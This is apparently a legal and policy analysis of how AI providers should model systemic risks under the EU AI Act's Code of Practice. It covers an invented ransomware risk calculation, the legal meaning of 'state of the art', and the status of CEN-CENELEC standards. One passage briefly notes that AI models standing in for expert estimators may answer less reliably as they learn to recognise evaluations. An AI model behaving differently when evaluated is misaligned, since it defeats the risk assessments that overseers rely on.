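In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition that produced the nuclear industry's fault and event trees. They ask for less precise numbers and a more systematic record.

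An assessor works through a list of the AI system's characteristics, including its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can connect to. For each characteristic, the assessor traces paths to harm, both forwards from the characteristic and backwards from the harm. The assessor then gives each path a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. These levels are deliberately broad. The highest likelihood level, for example, covers anything from a one-in-ten chance to an even chance. A spreadsheet converts each pair of levels into an overall risk level.

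For every path, the assessor must record:

- the characteristic it starts from and the main steps
- the key assumptions, with reasons
- the quality and relevance of the evidence
- known uncertainties and possible biases
- the severity and likelihood levels
- how far the result would change if critical assumptions changed
- which parts of society the risk affects, and how the harm spreads or interacts with other risks

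An official could turn most of this list into questions for a provider with little editing. The list includes assumptions and a sensitivity analysis, whichever technique the assessor used to trace the path.

When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. Murray and colleagues instead gave each expert equal weight in the simulation. Either rule is defensible, but one could produce a much higher risk estimate than the other from the same experts, so a provider that reports a combined estimate should say how it combined the experts' judgments.

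When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a thorough assessment takes substantial resources and expertise. Their work shows that it is possible to specify such a record in detail, but gives little evidence of how well a company would complete it in a few weeks before a release.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A provider wants to estimate the damage from criminal groups that use its new model for ransomware attacks on European companies. It assumes that 200 groups make 8 attempts each a year, that 3% of attempts succeed, and that each success does €3 million of damage. The expected damage is 200 × 8 × 0.03 × €3 million = €144 million a year. The provider has decided in advance that it would accept up to €250 million, so it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

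It then varies one input at a time and leaves the others at their best guesses.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Expected damage a year | Value at which damage reaches €250M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3% | 2–6% | €96–288M | 5.2% |
| Damage per success | €3M | €1–10M | €48–480M | €5.2M |
| Attempts per group | 8 | 5–12 | €90–216M | 13.9 |
| Number of groups | 200 | 100–300 | €72–216M | 347 |

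Only a change in the success rate or the damage per success can by itself raise the total above the threshold. An official with limited time to review this risk model should focus on those two numbers, asking where the 3% came from and why a typical attack would cost €3 million rather than €6 million.

The table also understates how much the other two inputs matter. If there are 300 groups and each makes 12 attempts, both within the provider's own ranges, the expected damage is 300 × 12 × 0.03 × €3 million = €324 million. The two inputs could easily rise together, since a model that makes attacks easier might attract new groups and also let each group attack more often. Varying one input at a time can't reveal this combined effect, because each test holds the other inputs fixed.

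The provider could test pairs of inputs as well. Four inputs make six pairs, which is manageable, but ten inputs make 45.

A Monte Carlo simulation varies everything at once, but brings in choices of its own. Suppose that the provider treats the inputs as independent and the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. The average result is then just the product of the four averages, and nobody needs a computer to find it. Those averages depend on the shape of the curve that the provider fits to each range:

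- With a triangular curve, the average of an input is (lowest + most likely + highest) ÷ 3, and the expected damage comes to about €285 million.
- With a PERT curve, which Murray and colleagues used for quantities such as the number of attackers, the average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, and the expected damage comes to about €209 million.

Both results are well above €144 million because the ranges for the success rate and the damage extend further upwards than downwards, but only one exceeds the provider's limit. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the choice of curves, a technical detail that a summary would probably leave out. An official who asks for the assumptions should therefore ask for the curves as well as the ranges.

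### The same risk rated "moderate"

The provider's ten pages of prose might deal with the same risk like this (also invented): "Organised criminal groups show growing interest in AI tools. Most attempts to use our model for ransomware would fail, and the damage from successful attacks would usually be limited. We therefore assess the risk as moderate and acceptable."

A reviewer can no longer check most of the reasoning in this version, even though the text is consistent with the numerical version and the author may have had the same four numbers in mind.

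| What a reviewer wants to verify | Numerical model | "Moderate" narrative |
|---|---|---|
| How many attacks the provider expects | 200 groups × 8 attempts = 1,600 a year | Unknown: "growing interest" could mean 100 attempts or 10,000 |
| How often attacks succeed | 3%, with a range of 2–6% | Unknown: "most" would fail at a success rate of 3% or 30% |
| How much damage a success does | €3M, with a range of €1–10M | Unknown: "limited" has no figure |
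| Whether the conclusion follows | Yes, on the best guesses: €144M is below €250M | Unknown: nothing defines "moderate" or the limit of what is acceptable |
| Which assumptions matter most | Success rate and damage per success | Unknown |
| What would reverse the decision | For example, a success rate above 5.2% | Unknown |
| What changed since the last report | Any input with a new value | Only changes in wording |
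| Whether the assumptions are true | Only with outside evidence | Only with outside evidence, once someone has worked out what they are |

The last row matters because a numerical model can be transparent and still wrong. The reviewer knows exactly what success rate the provider assumes, but still has to find out whether it is correct.

### What the numbers can hide

The 3% estimate might come from a careful study of past attacks or from a guess in a meeting, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether more detailed models were worth building with the data now available, because the extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy. Data on cyber-attacks are patchy at best, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

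Wisakanto and colleagues use broad levels to avoid this kind of invented precision. But success rates of 3% and 6% would probably fall into the same level, even though the difference between them determines the result of the worked example. A provider that knows very little could reasonably choose broad levels, but it would then struggle to show that a risk was just under a limit.

Combining experts' answers can hide disagreement in a similar way. Suppose five experts put the success rate at 2% and a sixth puts it at 8%. The average is 3%, the figure in the worked example. But if the sixth expert is right, the expected damage is €384 million and the provider should not have accepted the risk. That expert may be badly wrong, or may be the only one who has seen the latest attacks. The official can ask which is true only if the provider reports the individual estimates.

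Real disagreements can be larger. Murray and colleagues had both human and AI estimates for only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The humans expected AI to increase the damage far more than the AI estimators did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. Experts can also make mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the starting figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

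The most serious problem is that the structure of the model may be wrong. A sensitivity analysis normally changes the numbers in a formula but not the formula itself. The worked example assumes that each successful attack hits one company. If criminals instead broke into a software supplier and reached 200 of its customers, at a loss of €3 million each, that single attack would cost €600 million. Testing other values within the provider's ranges would not have revealed this, because the formula does not allow one attack to hit several companies. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own models, because rare but catastrophic attacks may cause much of the damage and are hard for experts to estimate.

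Analysts can test a model of flood damage against records of past floods, but no such records exist for large-scale harms from AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as experiments that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, which could test one part of a risk model. Another partial substitute is to build several risk models with different structures and compare their results. If their estimates of total damage differ but the same safeguard reduces damage most in all of them, the results can still help a provider decide what to fix.

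Even nine models cover only some of the ways criminals might use AI, so their combined result is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total. A provider whose scenarios add up to €144 million has not shown that the total cyber risk is below €250 million.

### Testing assumptions stated in words

A provider could reply that it doesn't need numbers to be open about its assumptions, and it would largely be right. It could rewrite the "moderate" narrative around three premises:

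- No group can get past the safeguards without help from inside the company.
- Any group skilled enough to manage it could carry out the same attacks without AI.
- Most victims can restore their systems from backups within days.

After giving its evidence for each premise, the provider would drop the premises one at a time and reconsider the rating. For example, the risk might stay moderate if victims take weeks to recover, but become high if outsiders can get past the safeguards. An official could then see which premises to examine most closely. The provider can also drop two premises together, which guards against the mistake in the worked example.

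Wisakanto and colleagues consider qualitative analysis essential for new or highly uncertain paths to harm, but still require the assessor to document the method, evidence and reasoning. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which qualitative assessments alone can't do. That is a fair criticism of the "moderate" narrative, but it seems too strong as a general rule, because two experts can disagree precisely about whether outsiders can get past a safeguard without using numbers.

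Compounding changes are hard to describe accurately in words. In the worked example, the number of groups and the attempts per group each rose by half, which multiplied the damage by 2.25. If a provider writes that there may be "somewhat more" groups making "somewhat more" attempts, two careful readers could easily disagree about whether the risk is still moderate. The provider could define "moderate" as less than €250 million a year, but calling the risk moderate would then be a numerical claim, and the provider would need to show how it reached it.

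How useful numerical estimates are depends on the risk. For ransomware, a provider can draw on past attacks, ransom payments and a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, so it would need a good reason to offer no figures. For loss of control, a simulation would rest mostly on guesses, and the Office would probably learn more from a short list of premises, with a written explanation of how the conclusion would change if each one were wrong.

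## How a modelling method comes to count as state of the art

A provider choosing among these methods needs to know which count as state of the art under the Code. The AI Act uses the phrase without defining it, but the Code's glossary defines it in one line.

### Two definitions in the glossary

Samwald and colleagues define state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice, which they define separately, means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time.

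The Code therefore sets the state of the art above best practice. The definition of "appropriate" confirms this order by listing best practices first, then the state of the art, then more innovative methods that go beyond it. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for at least the state of the art. If every provider sent the AI Office prose and sincerely thought prose was the best available method, prose would only be best practice. So a provider can't defend its ten pages on cyber-attacks by showing that its competitors sent the same.

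The phrase "goes beyond" in the definition makes more sense as a rule about evidence than when read literally. Agreement among providers isn't enough to show that a method is state of the art, but it doesn't disqualify the method either. On a literal reading, if all providers adopted the best method in existence, their acceptance would make it best practice, and the state of the art would have to be something beyond it. Providers would then fall short of the standard by agreeing on the right method, which the drafters can hardly have meant.

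Because the definition mentions research, a published method can count as state of the art even if no company uses it. The definition doesn't specify who decides which methods are at the forefront. The European Commission's page on the Code does little to clarify this, describing the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices". That may be nearly true of model evaluations, which have a detailed appendix, but it is circular for risk modelling, where the practice the chapter outlines is to use state-of-the-art methods.

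### Similar phrases in German and EU law

Courts have had to interpret phrases like this before. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and distinguished three levels of technical standard:

- The "generally accepted rules of technology" are what most practitioners accept. An authority only has to find out the prevailing view, but the standard always lags behind new developments.
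- The "state of technology" (*Stand der Technik*) is the front of technical development. General acceptance no longer decides the matter, so authorities have to enter into disputes between experts.
- The "state of science and technology" is whatever the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers can't yet build it, the plant gets no licence.

German nuclear law imposed the third level. The Code's "best practice" resembles the first level, and its "state of the art" probably belongs at the second, whose name the German text of Article 55(1)(a) uses for model evaluations. The word "research" suggests the third level, but signatories have promised to *use* a method, and they can't use one that doesn't work yet. The German ruling doesn't bind the AI Office or the EU courts, which interpret EU law independently. But it describes the Office's difficulty well, because an official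 who applies the second level can't just count how many companies use a method.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of industry custom in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Under EU product liability law, a producer could escape liability for a defect if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to reveal it. The Court held that "knowledge" here meant the most advanced knowledge, whatever the practices and safety standards in the producer's industry, but only if that knowledge was accessible. To illustrate accessibility, Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

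A risk modelling paper that anyone can download in English is clearly accessible to an AI company, while a method that a competitor keeps secret is not. But the case was about what a producer could have known, and the Court did not say that producers must adopt every new method they could have read about. The case supports the Office on industry custom but does not settle how new or experimental a method can be before a provider may reasonably ignore it.

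Data protection and cybersecurity law are less demanding. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation tells organisations to choose security measures "taking into account the state of the art", the cost of implementation and the risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity lists similar factors and adds relevant standards. Because both laws treat the state of the art as one factor among several, an organisation can sometimes justify a weaker measure on the grounds that the best one costs too much. Measure 3.3 doesn't mention cost, so a provider that wants to argue that a method is too expensive has to rely on the Code's general recital on proportionality.

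A provider could also quote the Commission's draft request for technical standards on AI, which said that the state of the art doesn't necessarily imply the latest research "still in an experimental stage". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), which cites the request, finds the term "state of the art" so vague that it is almost circular, partly because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. Most AI risk modelling is still experimental, so the Commission's reading would suit providers well. For signatories, though, the Code's own definition takes priority, and "forefront of relevant research" is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes new research.

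### The Eder memo

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., April 2026) proposes a way to decide what qualifies as state of the art. The memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code, so the memo is well informed, but it has no official status.

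Its main claim is that scholars, civil society and independent experts establish the state of the art through scientific discussion, and that what providers do doesn't settle the question alone. It argues from the glossary that if best practice is what providers accept, a standard beyond best practice must get its authority from a wider group. A company, like anyone else, can still advance the state of the art if its claims hold up under peer review, independent reproduction or structured consultation of experts.

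The first step of that argument follows from the text more clearly than the second, because "forefront" could simply mean the most advanced method in existence, regardless of who recognises it. On that simpler reading, a provider that has built an excellent risk model and shown it to nobody outside the company already meets the standard, whereas Eder and colleagues' reading requires that outsiders can check the method first. Their reading is more practical for a regulator, which can hardly give credit for a method it can't check.

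The memo proposes three criteria, which The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) explains:

- Availability: providers must be able to adopt the method with existing technology. Its developer need not publish everything. Partial disclosure may be enough where full publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- Proportionality: the method should offer the best balance of effectiveness and burden. If a risk is uncertain or elevated, the precautionary principle justifies a more demanding method even at greater cost.
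- Verifiability: independent people must be able to examine the claims made for the method. The developer has to document how it works and, where it involves empirical testing, the results must be reproducible.

Eder and colleagues say these criteria are grounded in EU legal precedent. Availability does resemble the accessible knowledge in C-300/95, and proportionality resembles the weighing of cost in data protection law. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) connects proportionality to the Code's recitals and to the rule that light tests of a model lead to more extensive ones when the results warrant them. A provider could stage its risk modelling the same way, building a full simulation only where a simpler analysis put the risk close to the acceptable limit.

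The process itself has three steps:

1. Monitoring finds gaps in current risk management, for example when a new kind of risk appears.
2. Anyone with a solution, whether a company, a university or an independent expert, develops it and shares the evidence with the AI Office and, if appropriate, more widely.
3. The AI Office formally assesses whether the method meets the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art.

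The memo recommends that the Office publish guidance on how to judge effectiveness, open secure channels for submitting evidence, and give the Panel a formal role in disputed cases. It also recommends that the Office regularly consult researchers, AI safety institutes and evaluators, and keep a register of state-of-the-art measures with restricted access to sensitive details. The Future Society notes that providers can already learn about the state of the art through the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code. A register would also inform everyone else.

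It is safer to treat the Office's assessment in the third step as a record of what experts have already established than as the act that makes a method state of the art. If the assessment created the standard, no method could be state of the art before the first assessment, and Measure 3.3 would have had no content when companies signed the Code. The Code also doesn't provide for such an assessment. The distinction matters for enforcement because, if the assessment is only a record, the Office could also prove in an individual case what experts have established, and a provider could dispute it.

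### Applying the three criteria

The criteria rule out one candidate clearly and leave most of the others in dispute.

| Method | Availability | Proportionality | Verifiability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative with no recorded method | Pass | Fail for a dangerous model: cheap, but gives little protection against error | Fail: nobody can retrace the reasoning | Fails |
| Written scenarios with recorded choices and stated premises | Pass | Disputed: reasonable where data are scarce, weak where they exist | Pass | Disputed for cyber-attacks, stronger for loss of control |
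| Fault trees and event trees | Pass: in use for decades | Disputed: good for systems with known parts, poor for open-ended use | Pass | Passes for parts of a risk, disputed for the whole |
| Bayesian networks | Disputed: the technique is mature, but reliable probabilities are scarce | Disputed: the extra detail may not be worth the work | Pass if the provider shares the probability tables | Disputed |
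| Expert estimates with Monte Carlo simulation | Pass for cyber-attacks, unproven for loss of control | Disputed: heavy work, but realistic for a large company | Pass with human experts, disputed with AI models in their place | Closest to a pass for cyber-attacks |
| Probabilistic risk assessment adapted for AI | Disputed: its spreadsheet was in early testing in 2025 | Disputed: thorough but demanding | Pass | Disputed |

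Simulation does best on cyber-attacks partly because SaferAI has already built nine such models from public data and a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. A large AI company can't easily claim that it lacks the resources to build them, though a small provider might. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent catalogue exists for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, so a good result for cyber-attacks doesn't carry over to those risks.

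A provider could save effort by asking an AI model to simulate the experts, as SaferAI did for eight of its nine models. The workshop paper warns that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. AI systems' answers may also become less trustworthy as the systems get better at recognising an evaluation. The paper doesn't reject the practice, since human experts are scarce, but it calls for human oversight and much better validation.

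Proportionality is the hardest criterion to apply, because it requires some measure of a method's effectiveness. An official can compare what two methods cost, but not how accurately they predict disasters that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest weaker checks, such as a sensitivity analysis and a test of whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A risk model that passes both is less vulnerable to a single bad estimate, but it may still be wrong.

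### What the lack of consensus means for the duty

The workshop behind the paper brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance. The paper compares two leading proposals. SaferAI's step-by-step attack models help a provider see which step of an attack to block, while the Bayesian network for risk thresholds is meant to show a regulator when a threat has crossed a limit that justifies an audit or a pause.

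Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field will need several risk models, partly because different questions call for different designs. They don't choose between the two proposals they call "leading". Several of the paper's authors helped to develop one or the other, so that label is partly their own judgement.

The paper also states that there is currently no consensus on what the state of the art is. A provider's lawyer would probably quote that sentence first, but it appears in the introduction, with a citation to the memo by Eder and colleagues, and is not a result of the workshop. It still carries some weight, because it comes from people who have proposed their own methods and so had a strong incentive to claim that the question was settled.

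Experts who disagree about which method is best can still agree that some risk models are inadequate. This is the answer to a lawyer who argues that nobody can fall short of a standard the experts can't identify. The same paper reports general agreement that, for many types of question, a risk model should break the path from hazard to harm into a structured sequence, though experts dispute how finely to divide it. A provider whose ten pages go straight from "criminals obtain access" to "a hospital shuts down" is outside that agreement, whichever method eventually prevails.

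Capability tests and safety cases are also common substitutes for risk modelling, but according to the paper, neither can replace it. Capability tests don't measure risk, on this view, because they show what a model can do but not how likely or severe the harm would be. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, should instead draw on the results of risk modelling.

There is no such agreement on whether a model needs numbers. Jackson and colleagues favour quantitative models and consider scenarios without numbers insufficient for setting defensible thresholds. But their workshop participants were sceptical of added complexity when data are poor, and the Code allows estimates in words. If a provider divides the attack into steps and gives reasons for each in writing, the Office would struggle to reject the model as outdated only because it contains no probabilities.

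There is a much stronger case for counting explicit assumptions as part of the minimum. Workshop participants emphasised that a risk model depends on many assumptions, and the paper proposes a system for tracking each one with its evidence and a confidence level. It calls this more tractable than testing a model against real outcomes, and recommends incentives for developers to disclose assumptions in a structured form. SaferAI's models and the adapted form of probabilistic risk assessment also record assumptions. A provider would struggle to find a serious published method that lets the analyst leave them out.

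The case for counting sensitivity analysis as state of the art is reasonable but weaker. Both of those methods include one, and Jackson and colleagues recommend it for showing where the uncertainty lies. They also warn that it may show that the conclusions change significantly as the inputs vary within their plausible range, which an official would want to know before relying on the result. But the workshop treated it as a promising check on quality, not yet as an accepted requirement. The Office could argue that state-of-the-art modelling now includes a sensitivity analysis, and might well succeed on cyber-attacks, where published examples exist.

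The AI Office would find the argument harder to make for harmful manipulation, because the paper covers only cyber-attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control.

### How much weight a paper carries

Since the glossary refers to research, the Office and a provider may both cite academic papers. A paper can be evidence of where the forefront is, though it doesn't define a legal duty. The strength of that evidence depends on who has checked the work.

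Peer review shows that specialists found a method's reasoning sound, but not that the method predicts anything. Journals are also slow compared with AI development. Jackson and colleagues cite SaferAI's work, their own Bayesian network and the adapted probabilistic risk assessment as online preprints or technical reports. Accepting only journal articles would exclude almost all the work at the forefront of AI risk modelling, but if the Office accepted every preprint, a provider could probably find one to support whatever it had already done.

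Replication is stronger evidence, but it can mean two things for a risk model. Another analyst might run the same code on the same estimates and get the same answer, which only shows that the calculation is correct. Giving a new group of experts the same questions is far more informative. SaferAI came close to this when it compared human and AI estimates for one risk model and found large differences. The Code's glossary defines reproducibility only for model evaluations, but the methods it suggests for showing it, such as reproduction by independent third parties or secure release of code and data to the AI Office, would suit risk models just as well.

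Use by an independent body may be the most persuasive of the three. American nuclear regulators gave fault trees this support by using them in their reactor study, but AI risk modelling has little comparable support so far. According to the workshop paper, much of the institutional infrastructure for validating and updating these models doesn't exist yet. The workshop participants also thought no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it.

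Independence is also a problem among researchers because the field is so small. Henry Papadatos helped to write SaferAI's models, the memo on the criteria and the workshop paper. Anna Wisakanto led the work on adapting probabilistic risk assessment and is also an author of both later papers. This overlap isn't improper in a new field, but a provider could fairly complain if the Office treated the three as independent confirmation of one another. Support from a university group or a national AI security institute that had no part in the original work would count for more.

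### Can providers know their duty in advance?

Providers could object that a standard doesn't tell them what to do if it changes with each new paper. Carey (2025) makes a related criticism in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk turns scientific uncertainty into legal uncertainty and leaves private companies to make key decisions about what the concept covers. Carey's criticism is about the category of risk, but Measure 3.3 adds a second uncertain term, "state of the art", for modelling methods. Christoph Winter, quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), says that many of the most consequential provisions in this area have more than one reasonable interpretation.

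interface, a technology policy think tank, describes a choice between rules so specific that they become obsolete before they take effect and rules so vague that companies don't know how to comply. If the drafters had named a specific method in July 2025, they would have done so five months before SaferAI published its cyber models.

In the Kalkar case, the German Constitutional Court rejected much the same complaint about nuclear law. It held that lawmakers could use open terms because rigid safety rules might hold back both technical progress and the protection of the public. The case only partly supports the Office, because a reactor operator needed a licence and so learned what the authority considered necessary before it started the plant. The AI Office approves nothing in advance, so an AI provider may learn that its method was inadequate only after the model is on sale.

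The uncertainty is smaller if the Office judges each risk model by what was accessible when the provider did the work. A provider that finished its modelling in March would not be at fault for missing a paper published in April, although it might have to consider that paper at the next update. The Court of Justice used a similar cut-off in C-300/95, where the relevant knowledge was that at the time the producer put the product into circulation.

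Signatories also have a regular opportunity to look for new methods, because Measure 1.3 of the Code requires them to assess their Framework at least every 12 months after release and keep it "at least state-of-the-art". At that point, a provider could review the literature, choose a method for a given risk, and record why it rejected the main alternatives. The Office might still disagree, but it would then have to explain which accessible method was better for that risk and why.

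## Technical standards and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

A European technical standard could settle many of these disputes in advance, because EU law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the duties it covers. No such standard exists for systemic risk, and the Commission has given no public sign that it has requested one.

### Who writes the standards

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, are private organisations. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, from 34 countries. In June 2021 the two set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, which experts join through their national body.

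A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements the standard should cover.
2. A working group of JTC 21 writes a draft.
3. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment, in a stage called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

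Only the last step creates the "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains in its FAQ that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance. If a cited standard covered risk modelling and a provider followed it, the AI Office would have to show that the provider's work still fell short of the Act.

The AI Office has some influence on JTC 21's drafting. Seven European Commission officials, five of them from the AI Office, follow the committee as observers, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. They advise on the law but don't draft or vote. The Commission also considers that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content, as long as the procedure is lawful and the text matches the legislation. So the Office could refuse to cite a weak standard on risk modelling, but it couldn't write its preferred method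 into one.

### The legal status of a cited standard

The leading case is *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), in which the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The Court can therefore interpret such a standard. For example, if one required providers to record their "significant" assumptions, the Court could decide what "significant" means.

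The ruling did not make standards compulsory. A manufacturer could still prove by other means that its product met the legal requirements.

The judgment also affects drafts. In the same reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until it is cited. An official can mention a JTC 21 draft to a provider, but can't treat a departure from it as a breach.

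### Three ways to comply with Article 55

Article 55(2) of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". They may follow a harmonised standard, which gives them a presumption of conformity to the extent that it covers their duties. Providers that do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

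Following the Code protects a provider less than following a standard would, because it creates no presumption of conformity. A signatory that fully follows Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, has good evidence of compliance, but the Office does not presume that it has complied.

The word "published" could refer to either of two dates. CEN and CENELEC publish a standard first, and the Commission cites it afterwards, sometimes months later. If signatories could no longer rely on the Code after the first date, they would have neither the Code nor the presumption of conformity until the citation. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that gap, so "published" probably refers to the citation. For the same reason, a standard that covered only model evaluations should not end a provider's right to rely on the Code for risk modelling.

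### Where the work stands in December 2026

The Commission sent its first request on AI in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025. The current request covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. The Commission's FAQ confirms that the standards now in development "focus specifically on high-risk AI systems".

One of them, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed all the steps. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

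The standard closest to risk modelling is prEN 18228, a draft on AI risk management. JTC 21 began the project in April 2024. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the committee finalised a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. The enquiry version dates from May 2026. In Germany, public comment on the bilingual version ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

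EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the risk management standard moved at the same pace, the Commission would cite it around the middle of 2027. Even then, following the standard would not give providers a presumption of conformity under Article 55, because it covers AI systems, not general-purpose models.

The Act provides for standards on systemic risk. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). That qualification seems to leave the timing of the general-purpose model standards largely to the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in November 2025 that the Commission was delaying this work to test the Code first, which could leave companies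 without legal certainty until at least 2030.

### What existing standards require about method

Providers and the Office can already consult three international standards on risk, none of which the Commission has cited for the AI Act. ISO 31000 sets out a process for managing risk in any organisation. IEC 31010 catalogues about 40 assessment techniques, including fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks, the Delphi method and Monte Carlo simulation. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the ISO 31000 process to AI.

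All three are guidance on what an organisation "should" do, so a company can't fail them the way it can fail a standard made of requirements. The JTC 21 draft does contain requirements.

| Standard | Named technique | Recorded assumptions | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | None required | Recommended: analysts should document assumptions and tell decision-makers about them | Recommended as something to consider: "sensitivity and confidence levels" |
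| IEC 31010 (2019) | Many described, none required | Recommended | Explained, not required |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | None required | Recommended, following ISO 31000 | As in ISO 31000 |
| prEN 18228 (May 2026 draft) | None in the clause headings | A "risk management file" is required, but no heading mentions assumptions | No heading mentions it |

The last row is based on headings because the free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) omits the text of the requirements, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the full draft. The clause on risk estimation could still require recorded assumptions or a sensitivity analysis, but it is less likely to require a named technique. The introduction notes that "other standards or regulations" can require specific methods for particular AI systems, which suggests that the drafters did not mean to require a specific method for all systems.

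The draft also borrows from ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. That standard requires manufacturers to analyse risks and keep a risk management file, while a separate technical report describes fault trees and other techniques they may use. JTC 21 seems to be taking the same approach.

Following ISO 31000 does not by itself meet the duty in Article 55. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company could include profit or reputation, whereas the Act addresses harm to the public. The Commission rejected another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for quality management under the Act partly because its concept of risk differed from the Act's in the same way.

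The international standards are more useful to the Office as evidence of normal practice. The most widely used general standard on risk recommends documenting assumptions, so a provider can't easily call a request for them unusual. The IEC catalogue has included sensitivity analysis since its first edition in 2009. The standards don't make either practice a legal duty, but they make it harder for a large AI company to explain why it skipped one.

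The JTC 21 draft defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". This helps the provider, because it is close to what the Code calls best practice and less demanding than the "forefront" that signatories have promised. The difference comes from the high-risk rules, which, like the European Commission's 2025 request, refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. If a future standard on systemic risk copied the draft's definition, it could weaken the requirements for risk modelling.

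### What a future standard could settle

A standard on systemic risk could most easily specify what a provider must record. A hypothetical clause might require the provider to write down every assumption that could reverse its decision, the evidence for it, and what would follow if it were wrong. The ransomware provider from the worked example would have to record that it assumed a 3% success rate, explain where the figure came from, and state that the risk becomes unacceptable if the rate exceeds 5.2%. A provider that reasons in words could meet the same clause by listing its premises and working out what would follow without each one.

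The ten pages of prose would fail that clause however well they were written. An official would only have to point to the missing entries, whereas the Code's current wording requires the official to prove first that a state-of-the-art method includes them.

A standard could also extend the Code's rules on staff qualifications and outside review from model evaluations to risk modelling. JTC 21's high-risk draft already has a clause on staff competence, so there is precedent for a similar clause on risk modelling.

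A standard would probably leave the choice of risk model open, because a drafting committee that needs broad agreement is unlikely to settle on one technique for risks as different as ransomware and loss of control. The committee could more plausibly list several techniques in an annex and require the provider to explain its choice.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission says its criteria for assessing standards include clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that are reproducible and objectively verifiable. A requirement to "use a suitable method" would do badly on both criteria, while a duty to record assumptions would do well, since an auditor can see whether the record exists. Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources, which could count against rules on who builds the risk model. But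 the Commission evidently doesn't apply that criterion strictly, since it has cited a standard on quality management, which is largely about how a company organises itself.

### Delay, industry influence and premature rules

The first objection is that standards take too long. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request on AI and its first citation. If the Commission requested a standard on systemic risk in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would arrive around mid-2030, which fits Bertuzzi's report. The delays have already affected the law. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, list the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

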